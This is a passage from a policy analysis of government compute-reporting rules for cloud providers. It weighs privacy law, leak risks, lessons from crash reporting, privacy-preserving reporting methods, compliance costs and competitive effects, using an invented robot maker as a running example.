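Robots record people who never agreed to it. A household robot films rooms, children and visitors, and its developer may store the video with a cloud provider to train the next model. The provider would see the video only by opening the customer's files, since invoices and order forms don't include it. Opening those files is also the surest way to find out that the customer works on robots, so a rule that pressed providers to identify robotics work more accurately would push them towards some of the most private data they hold.

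Identity checks affect fewer people. At Tallowmere, they would mainly concern the two founders. But when a hobbyist rents a single chip, the customer is a private person, so even the invoice is personal data.

Reports can reveal trade secrets even if they name no one. The figures most useful for monitoring self-improving AI are especially sensitive, because the share of its chips that a developer uses for experiments shows how it plans to compete.

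People also have a broader interest in using computers without the government watching. Cloud companies serve newspapers, law firms and political parties as well as AI developers. A classifier that runs all the time monitors all of these customers, whereas a regulator can ask about one named company without involving the others.

| What the provider reports or examines | Personal data | Trade secrets | Other customers |
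|---|---|---|---|
| National totals of chips sold | None | Few, unless one buyer dominates | Unaffected |
| A company's name, chips and hours | Little | Size and timing of its projects | Unaffected if the threshold is high |
| Owners' identity papers | A lot | Few | Affected if everyone must show papers |
| Declared purpose | Little | Some | Must answer a question |
| Power and traffic readings | Little | Many | Under constant observation |
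| Code, training data and robot recordings | A great deal | Nearly all | Affected if the provider searches everyone's files |

### What US law lets a provider hand over

The main legal obstacle in the United States is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer "computer storage or processing services" to the public from giving the government information about their customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The few exceptions include the customer's consent and an imminent danger to life.

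The January 2024 draft rule for cloud companies would have required such disclosures, including a foreign customer's address and means of payment. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, point out that the draft described cloud companies in almost the same words as the act, so it would have ordered companies covered by the act to do what the act forbids. The rule rested on a 1970s law giving the president general emergency powers. Courts normally prefer a later and more specific law, in this case the act, and an executive order cannot override either law.

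Salgado oversaw law enforcement requests and information security at Google for 13 years, and Litt was the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies. The draft rule did not mention the problem, and no court had to settle it because the draft never became final.

Congress could remove the obstacle by writing an exception into the act, as it did for the reports that online companies must file when they find images of child sexual abuse. The act also does not restrict all compute reporting. NVIDIA's sales records should fall outside it because selling a chip is not a storage or processing service. The computing that Google or Meta does for itself should also fall outside it because that is not a service to the public.

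Requests about a named customer fit the act much better than routine reports do. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, notes that an agency with the power to issue its own subpoenas can use one to get a customer's name, address and means of payment. Login addresses may require a court order, and detailed readings from a training run probably would. To check developers' reports under SB 27 against cloud invoices, California would need to give its regulator subpoena power.

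The US Constitution protects business records less than the act does. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026). This rule, called the third-party doctrine, would cover everything a customer stores in the cloud if courts read it broadly.

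The Court has since narrowed it. In 2018 it decided that police conduct a "search" when they get days or months of a phone's location records from the phone company, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this to a few hours of location data held by Google. Police in that case had found a bank robber through a geofence warrant, which covers every phone near a certain place at a certain time. Justice Kagan wrote in her opinion that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

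*Chatrie* probably doesn't protect Tallowmere's chip-hours, because they don't show where anyone goes. But recordings from a household robot show the inside of a home in far more detail than a phone's location does, so a government that wanted them from a cloud company would struggle to argue that it didn't need a warrant.

### Records in another country

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data about people but not about companies. It covers the home addresses of a German robot maker's founders and video of anyone a robot can identify, but not the company's chip-hours. It requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the January 2024 draft conflicted with this requirement because it would have made providers keep foreign customers' details for two years after those customers last used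 their accounts.

Suppose the German company rents chips in Frankfurt from an American cloud company, and a US agency demands the records. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, requires American providers to hand over records they control, wherever they store them. Under the GDPR, a foreign order alone does not justify sending personal data abroad. The provider could send the chip-hours and withhold the founders' addresses, but the agency may need the addresses to find out who owns the company. One solution is for providers to report to an authority in their own country, which then passes on what its law allows.

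US reporting rules can conflict with China's Data Security Law, which forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The remote access rule of November 2026 mostly avoids this conflict, because data centres do not have to send the US government a list of their customers. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China does require a list of expected remote users. BIS might count as a law enforcement agency because it enforces export law, so a careful Chinese cloud company might well ask Beijing before agreeing to provide the list.

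### The objections of 2024

When the US government invited comments on the January 2024 draft, the privacy objections were mostly about the identity checks. These would have applied to every foreign customer of a US cloud company, however little computing it rented.

They would also have affected Americans, who would have had to show that they were not foreign. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that a driving licence would not prove this, since visitors can get one, so providers would probably ask for a passport or residence card. Providers would then keep copies in case an auditor asked for them. The group was particularly concerned about journalists and dissidents, and wanted providers to destroy the copies promptly.

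Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that large stores of customer data would attract both hackers and government demands. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) calls the identity checks a threat to free speech online. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, and several other associations thought the checks could erode foreign customers' trust, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly and ineffective. Unlike the civil liberties groups, the business groups had commercial reasons to oppose the rule.

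The part of the draft about AI models drew fewer complaints about privacy, though the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it far too vague. It covered models that could help with "social engineering", meaning tricking people into giving away things like passwords, or with spreading disinformation. Almost any model that writes text could help with either, so a provider might have had to report every foreigner who trained a large one.

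Heim and colleagues, who support compute reporting, would limit oversight to customers whose computing costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and few individuals spend that much. They add that providers can identify these customers without looking at anything confidential. This is a reasonable defence of reports on very large training runs, but it does not justify passport checks for someone who rents one server. Those checks came from the 2021 order against foreign hackers, not from AI policy. SIIA and its partners asked the government to consider the AI reports separately. Doing so would have removed most of the privacy objections, but not the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

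### When the records leak

Reports and the records behind them are also worth stealing. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Between April and July 2026, the firm examined 32 clusters from 25 providers, and at some of them it could reach other customers' data using publicly known weaknesses.

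One provider's dashboard was supposed to show each customer only its own readings, but the access key behind it could fetch every customer's. With the key, the testers could see how busy other customers' chips were, how many requests their models were answering and their project names. The customers included banks, AI research institutions and the intelligence agency of a large country. The readings also covered customers of companies that resold the provider's chips.

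Regulators would want much the same information from a reporting scheme. They have trouble finding resellers' customers, and a project name can reveal a training run's purpose, which can't be learned from power readings. If Tallowmere named a project "two-arm-picker", anyone with that key could have learned that Tallowmere was working on robots.

Another provider had set its network keys incorrectly, so the testers could list 532 machines and other endpoints, some with names that suggested they belonged to other customers. At a third, they ran commands in another customer's account, which they had arranged for the test. Nanos and colleagues report that all the providers fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they had.

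The readings existed for business reasons, so a reporting rule would not have created these weaknesses. But it could make them more harmful if it required providers to store detailed readings for years, because an intruder would then find years of a customer's readings instead of last week's. A government database would be an even more attractive target because it would combine records from every provider. Insiders could also leak those records. In 2020 journalists published findings from more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports that banks had sent to the US Treasury.

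Nanos and colleagues say that leading AI developers already rent bare-metal servers and restrict the cloud company's access to them. This protects the developers' models from a badly run provider, but it also leaves the provider with less to report.

### What crash reports gave away

US rules on automated cars show how reporting works for machines similar to robots. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current terms and covers cars that drive themselves and cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. A company must file a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

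A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must also file monthly reports of most minor collisions involving self-driving cars. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NVIDIA and Qualcomm are on the list of companies that must comply, because the order treats software and other components of a driving system as vehicle equipment. These chip makers must therefore already report on machines that use their products, but only on crashes they learn about, not on sales or computing. They don't have to report a crash if another company has already filed the same information.

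NHTSA decided in advance that a company could ask to keep three parts of the form secret: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA makes the rest public on the grounds that police reports and crash databases contain similar facts. That argument would not apply to compute, since no public database lists how many chips a company rents.

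Tesla has used these exceptions far more than its competitors, blacking out 99.9 percent of its written accounts while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Tesla also files about 85 percent of the reports on supervised systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert thinks Tesla's systems also drive more miles than anyone else's, so the number of reports alone does not prove they are more dangerous.

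The reports still show the city, month, type of car, road, speed and time of each crash. Lambert has matched some reports to particular fatal accidents by comparing these details with local news stories. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further matches in November. Tesla's redactions kept the account of the driving secret, but a reporter could still identify some of the accidents. A compute report without a customer's name could have the same weakness. If it gave the city, the month and 2,048 chips, a competitor could probably guess that the customer was Tallowmere.

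After *The Washington Post* sued for the data, Tesla argued in court that it should stay secret because rivals could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its systems, according to The Drive. In 2026 a federal judge agreed that the written accounts and version data were confidential, but found that NHTSA had not shown what harm would come from revealing whether cars were in suitable conditions (*Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, Mealey's, 2026).

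Soon afterwards, in May, Tesla released its accounts of all 17 self-driving taxi crashes it had reported up to March. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces them. In seven, someone else hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In five, the system drove the car into an obstacle such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck. In two others, a remote driver had taken over and hit a fence or a barrier. Other self-driving companies, including Waymo and Zoox, had published such accounts all along. Tesla's secrecy seems to have hurt its reputation as much as it protected its technology.

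A simple field on the form can also reveal a lot. Electrek (2026) noticed a third crash with a remote driver, in Houston, because Tesla had entered "Remote" as the operator type. This is encouraging for compute reporting, since a form could likewise list "robotics" without describing the robot.

NHTSA can read information withheld from the public, and it cited seven of the reports when it stepped up an investigation into whether Tesla's system detects when glare or dust is blocking its cameras. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a company reports badly. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it was investigating why numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

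Companies can also avoid reporting by not collecting the data they would have to report. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford gathered data from its cars to improve the system, but had not set them up to send crash data. It learned of one crash from social media after two weeks, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to find such crashes. The same rule for cloud companies would close this loophole, but it would also require them to watch their customers more closely.

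### Ways to report less

A provider could publish or report only totals, such as the number of chips its robotics customers use altogether. This protects individual customers if there are enough of them. Suppose there are three, with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 chips, and the provider publishes the total of 10,000. The second customer can subtract its own 3,000 and conclude that its largest competitor has at most 7,000, which is close to the true 6,000. Statistical agencies often withhold figures like this or merge them with others. Totals would show whether robotics was growing, but a regulator could not use them to check what Tallowmere had declared.

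Thresholds fully protect the privacy of small customers, because customers below the threshold are not reported. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would exclude individuals and almost all universities, since that much computing costs about $200 million at $3 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation. But a threshold low enough to cover robot models would also cover university laboratories and many small companies, so the argument that reporting would affect only very large companies fails for robots.

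Delaying publication helps protect trade secrets. If the regulator received Tallowmere's report immediately but published it a year later, the new robot would probably be on sale by then. The public would have to wait, as it did for Tesla's accounts, the oldest of which came out about ten months after the crash. For self-improving AI, a year is too long, given how steeply Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose in six months. Delay also doesn't help anyone who worries about the government itself having the information.

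An independent body could hold the records and answer only specific questions, such as whether a customer has crossed a threshold. This might also ease the problem with the Stored Communications Act. The act protects the content of communications from almost everyone, but its ban on sharing customer records applies only to sharing with "any governmental entity". A private body could perhaps receive them, though a court might treat it as part of the government if it worked only for a regulator. The body would also be a single target for hackers.

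Cryptography offers a way to add up a customer's computing without giving any one body the records. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips from provider A, 30,000 from B and 50,000 from C. Each provider splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| In thousands of chips | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
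| Provider A | 15 | 70 | −45 | 40 |
| Provider B | −20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Provider C | 60 | −35 | 25 | 50 |
| Total of the pieces received | 55 | 45 | 20 | 120 |

Each provider then reports only the total of its pieces. The regulator adds 55, 45 and 20 and learns that the developer rents 120,000 chips, but not how many come from each provider. The pieces look random, so no provider learns another's number from them. This is a simple case of secure multi-party computation. It would show the regulator that a developer had left a cloud company out of its report, but not which one. The method also depends on every provider entering the right number and recognising the same customer, who is difficult to identify if the developer uses shell companies.

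Confidential computing could protect even the code and the training data. An auditor both sides trust would inspect Tallowmere's training program and calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. Tallowmere would then run the program in the protected part of the chips, and each chip would produce a signed statement with the fingerprint of what it ran. The regulator could confirm that Tallowmere had used the approved program without seeing it. A fingerprint of the training data could work the same way.

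The provider could no longer look inside if something seemed wrong. The statement also proves only which program ran, so someone still has to read the program and decide whether it trains a robot. That review is manageable for a final training run, which uses one version of the code for weeks. It would work badly for automated AI research, where agents may rewrite their experiments hundreds of times a day and each new version has a fingerprint that no auditor has approved.

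## What would reporting do to competition between firms and countries?

Many companies that rent out computing also build AI, or own shares in companies that do. If a reporting duty made them look more closely at their customers' work, they could learn the plans of customers who compete with them. Reporting also costs money, which small companies can less easily afford. Customers who disliked the reporting might rent from providers in other countries.

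### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A reporting duty for cloud companies could create a conflict of interest, as Matsakis (2023) described in *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*. The White House was considering such a duty in September 2023, when Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. If a promising start-up rented computing from Microsoft to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Microsoft would have to report the start-up to the government.

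This example is less worrying than it sounds, because Microsoft would already know about the purchase from billing the customer, and the report would go to the Commerce Department, not to OpenAI. Matsakis's stronger argument is that as fixed compute thresholds go out of date, officials might want other signs of danger, and cloud companies would then have to study the work of customers they compete with.

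Conflicts of interest between cloud providers and their customers are common. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud market, and that each can be a customer's supplier, competitor and investor at once. Ramzanali argues that companies with so many products have an incentive to watch their customers' businesses, and they could watch many of them. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Google has boasted that 70 percent of generative AI start-ups use its cloud, though the institute doubts the figure.

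Robotics has the same overlaps. Google rents out chips and develops Gemini Robotics, and Amazon designs its own warehouse robots. Nscale is taking a stake in Figure and could rent chips to Figure's competitors. NVIDIA supplies much of the industry, offers its own robot models, and has also invested in Figure. But nearly all robot makers buy NVIDIA's chips, so it gains when any of them succeeds, and its conflict of interest is probably milder than that of a cloud company with a stake in a single robot maker.

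Suppose Tallowmere, the fictional maker of warehouse robots, rents 2,048 chips from a cloud company that owns part of a competitor. The provider already knows the number of chips and the dates from its billing records, so it would learn nothing new by reporting only those facts. Heim and colleagues think billing data is enough to identify the largest customers. This is a good reply to Matsakis for self-improving AI, where the first step is to find the few companies with enough chips. The reply is weaker for robots, because the provider would have to ask what the computing was for, and would then learn that Tallowmere was training a model for two-armed robots.

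Tallowmere could avoid this by declaring its purpose directly to the regulator, together with its order number. The provider would report the chip-hours for the same order, and the regulator could match the two. Ramzanali would combine customer checks with rules that separate cloud companies from businesses that compete with their customers and require cloud companies to treat customers neutrally. That would remove much of the conflict, but it would be a far bigger change than a reporting rule.

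A provider can also be too lenient with a company it has invested in. It profits when that company grows, so it has a reason to overlook warning signs there and to ask competitors for more documents. A reporting trigger that leaves little to the provider's judgement, such as a fixed amount of compute, makes this favouritism harder.

### What the paperwork would cost

The US Commerce Department estimated that its January 2024 draft rule for cloud companies would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total (Federal Register, 2024). The low figure covers a core group of directly affected companies, and the high one covers whole industries that resell cloud services. Commerce did not know how many small companies rented out computing, or how many foreign resellers large companies had.

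The Commerce Department expected each provider to need 274 hours on average to understand the rule and set up its identity checks, then 91 hours a year to update and certify them. Providers that had to deal with foreign resellers and reports would need another 184 hours. A report on an AI training run would take about 20 minutes. The government's work could well take longer, since the department expected two officials to spend ten hours each on every notification.

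A fixed cost is a bigger burden for a small company. If staff time costs $120 an hour, the first 274 hours cost about $33,000. The table compares this with the yearly revenue of three invented providers that rent out all their H100s around the clock at $3 an hour.

| Provider's size | Yearly income | Set-up cost as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | $210,000 | 16 percent |
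| 1,000 H100s | $26 million | 0.13 percent |
| 100,000 H100s | $2.6 billion | 0.001 percent |

A company with 1,000 chips would hardly notice the time spent on reporting, but one with a single server might give up. The gap would be somewhat smaller in practice, because a large provider has more customers to check and would need more hours than average.

A compute threshold could exempt the smallest providers, but it would then be hard to cover robots. One server with eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation performs about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, roughly enough to train a robot model like GR00T N1. A yearly threshold low enough for robotics would therefore apply even to a provider with one such server. Commerce considered exempting small providers from the January 2024 draft but decided against it because malicious users could have gone to them.

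The September 2024 draft, in a later issue of the Federal Register (2024), would have applied to AI developers and owners of very large clusters. BIS expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies were over the thresholds, the most BIS thought likely. That is similar to the work of setting up the identity checks, but BIS described all the companies concerned as well-resourced. The high thresholds would have protected small firms.

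Nobody could check these forecasts against real costs, because neither draft became a final rule. The forecasts also came from the Commerce Department, which proposed the rules and had a reason to make them look cheap. Banks' experience suggests that the cost depends mostly on how much searching a provider has to do. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent an average of $126 million each on anti-money-laundering work, almost three-quarters of Commerce's highest estimate for the whole cloud industry. Banks monitor huge numbers of payments for signs of crime, which is far more work than sending a regulator a few invoices. A duty to search customers' computing for signs of robotics would be closer to what banks do.

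The rules would affect robot start-ups mainly as customers. At $3 per chip-hour, Tallowmere's 90-day order costs about $13 million, so a few hours of paperwork would not noticeably affect its budget. A delay could hurt more. If the provider took three weeks to check a customer's owners, a start-up with one product would have to wait, while a large company could move chips from another project.

A rule that covered only rented chips would favour companies rich enough to buy their own, such as Tesla, over those that rent, such as Figure.

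### Would customers leave?

The most common economic objection is that customers would take their business abroad. In 2024, SIIA and other trade associations warned that identity checks could erode foreign customers' trust in American cloud companies. Under the January 2024 draft, a Brazilian company would have had to identify its owners to rent from Amazon, and could have chosen a local provider that required less information. A client briefing on JD Supra, a website for legal commentary, noted that the draft did not directly apply to non-US providers but said it would probably affect anyone who sold or used cloud services built on American technology.

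The associations' members deal with foreign customers every day, but they would also have had to pay for the checks. The rule they warned about never took effect, so there is no record of how many customers would have left.

Chinese companies provide better evidence that some customers avoid being watched. Until November 2026, they could legally rent American chips in the United States or elsewhere. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, writes that Alibaba and ByteDance used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. This is plausible, but Tan adds that much less is known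 about what Chinese companies rent inside the United States, so the preference may be weaker than it appears.

Most customers would find it harder to leave. Much of the computing that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia is under contracts of five to seven years. Ramzanali adds that cloud companies charge customers for taking their data out, and that large datasets take a long time to move. For a robot developer, these fees may not matter much. If Tallowmere had 100,000 hours of video at 2 gigabytes an hour, and its provider charged 5 cents per gigabyte, moving everything would cost:

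100,000 × 2 × $0.05 = $10,000

That is less than a thousandth of its $13 million order. Tallowmere would have more trouble adapting its software to another provider's systems, and perhaps finding 2,048 free chips.

AI chips have been scarce for years. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2023 that start-ups depended on credits or special deals from large technology companies, and cited reports that Microsoft was rationing its own hardware. A reporting requirement for providers is unlikely to deter a company that needs chips badly enough to rent them from a direct competitor, as Anthropic does from xAI.

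Scarcity also limits the alternatives to American chips. Tan warns that the cost of vetting customers could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, which would come without American conditions, but notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips to export. This objection to vetting is therefore weak today, but it could become stronger when the shortage eases, since Southeast Asia is building data centres quickly.

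The objection is also much stronger for robotics than for self-improving AI. A company that automates its research on 100,000 chips could find that many in very few other places. A robot developer needs only a few hundred chips for a model like GR00T N1.7. If only one country required reports on robotics, the developer could probably avoid them by renting from a smaller provider abroad, though most American robot makers would have little reason to do so.

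### Southeast Asia after the November rule

BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 is the first real test of how the industry reacts. It combines customer checks with licence requirements, which can block a sale, so its effects will probably be larger than those of a reporting duty alone.

Malaysia has a lot of data centre investment at stake. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports from official figures that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of all investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. These figures predate the rule, so they don't measure how much it has cost.

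The evidence since then consists of impressions. A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not fled, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble finding money. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager added that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity partly to lock in the price, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese customers. Some of the capacity at risk might therefore have gone unbuilt even without the rule. Mustaffa spoke to these people within days of the rule taking effect, far too early to count cancelled projects.

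In Singapore, American buyers are exempt from the new licence requirement if the seller files reports, but local companies still need a licence. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects this to create a two-tier market. A Singaporean cloud company would have to wait for a licence that Amazon's local data centre did not need, even if both bought the same chips for the same kind of customer. Because reporting is less of a burden than licensing here, companies subject to reporting have an advantage over those that need permission. Singapore's government is discussing with US officials how its own companies could get "trusted access".

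The rule may also change how operators organise their data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for customers from China and other restricted countries separate from the rest. This would make it easier to stay within the rule's limit, but it could be wasteful, because idle chips in one part could not serve customers in the other.

So far, both governments have cooperated. Days after the rule took effect, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve any of them. The governments may be cooperating even though they find the rule burdensome. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, and Malaysia's data centres depend on American chips.

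### The robot race with China

China installs most of the world's new industrial robots and is home to AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids. American companies could reasonably question new duties that their main competitors would not share.

A reporting duty by itself would probably make little difference to this race. Denain and Rivière found that Western companies already take far longer than Chinese ones to build a factory. A 20-minute report would add almost nothing to that time. A duty could do more harm if it delayed training or leaked a company's plans, but lawmakers can avoid the delay by requiring a report without making the customer wait for approval.

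Restrictions on Chinese robot makers would probably not slow them much, since they can train a model like GR00T N1.7 abroad without exceeding the remote access rule's limit, or use Huawei's chips at home.

China could retaliate against stricter controls, and this might hurt American robot makers more than the paperwork of reporting would. When the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on its exports of rare earths, partly in response to American tariffs. Both sides later suspended these measures for a year. Tan, writing about the American defence industry, notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets. The electric motors in robots' joints need strong magnets too. A request for information gives China less reason to retaliate than a ban does, though Chinese officials might see the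 request as preparation for a ban.

A 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by the Asia Society, found that export controls impose significant costs on the American firms that make the protected technology. This suggests that the industry has good reason to fear controls in general. But it is weak evidence about the effects of reporting because, unlike a ban, a reporting requirement lets firms keep selling to their customers.

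If allied countries asked for the same reports, customers could not avoid them by moving between those countries, as a robot developer might by leaving Virginia for Frankfurt or Tokyo. Joint rules would also let American, European and Japanese cloud companies compete on equal terms.

Getting allies to agree would be difficult. Tan expects countries with many foreign customers to object to losing revenue and to American authority over data centres on their soil. Each country could address the objection to American authority by collecting the reports itself. To address the objection about revenue, the United States could extend the licence exemption that American buyers already have in Singapore to foreign companies that report. This would give companies in Singapore and Malaysia a commercial reason to join. It would not bring in China, so it would help more with competition among allies than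 with competition between the United States and China.

### Could reporting help providers?

Some companies have asked for reporting rules. Matsakis writes that OpenAI and Microsoft both proposed sharing information about large cloud customers with the government, and that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, argued for similar checks. OpenAI would have been one of the first customers reported. It may have seen the proposal as an easy way to reassure governments, or it may have expected the rules to burden smaller competitors more than itself.

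If checks are voluntary, a provider that checks its customers may lose some to one that doesn't, so careful providers can gain from rules that apply to everyone. In JD Supra's briefing, the January 2024 draft was expected to set a common baseline for the industry, which would have reduced this problem within the United States. A good reputation also has commercial value. In Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, a government spokesperson stresses the rule of law and says that Singapore does not condone companies that use their links with the country to break other countries' laws. A government that wants its companies to keep receiving American chips has good reason to say this. But no published figures appear to show that customers pay more, or stay longer, because a provider checks and reports on them.

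There is firmer evidence that governments accept reports in place of harsher controls, since the remote access rule's exemptions for American buyers and for recommender systems both depend on reports. Reporting also preserves a source of information that a ban destroys. Tan points out that when Chinese companies use American cloud services, US agencies may be able to learn how their AI is developing. The agencies lose that source if those companies move to Chinese chips at home.

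It is much less certain that reporting in 2024 would have prevented the stricter rule of 2026. The January draft would probably not have covered Megaspeed, which bought its own chips and built its own data centres. Regular reports on chip sales might have drawn attention to Megaspeed sooner, but Commerce was already investigating it in 2024. BIS announced the new rule only in November 2026, four days after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive. According to ABC News, he left after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.
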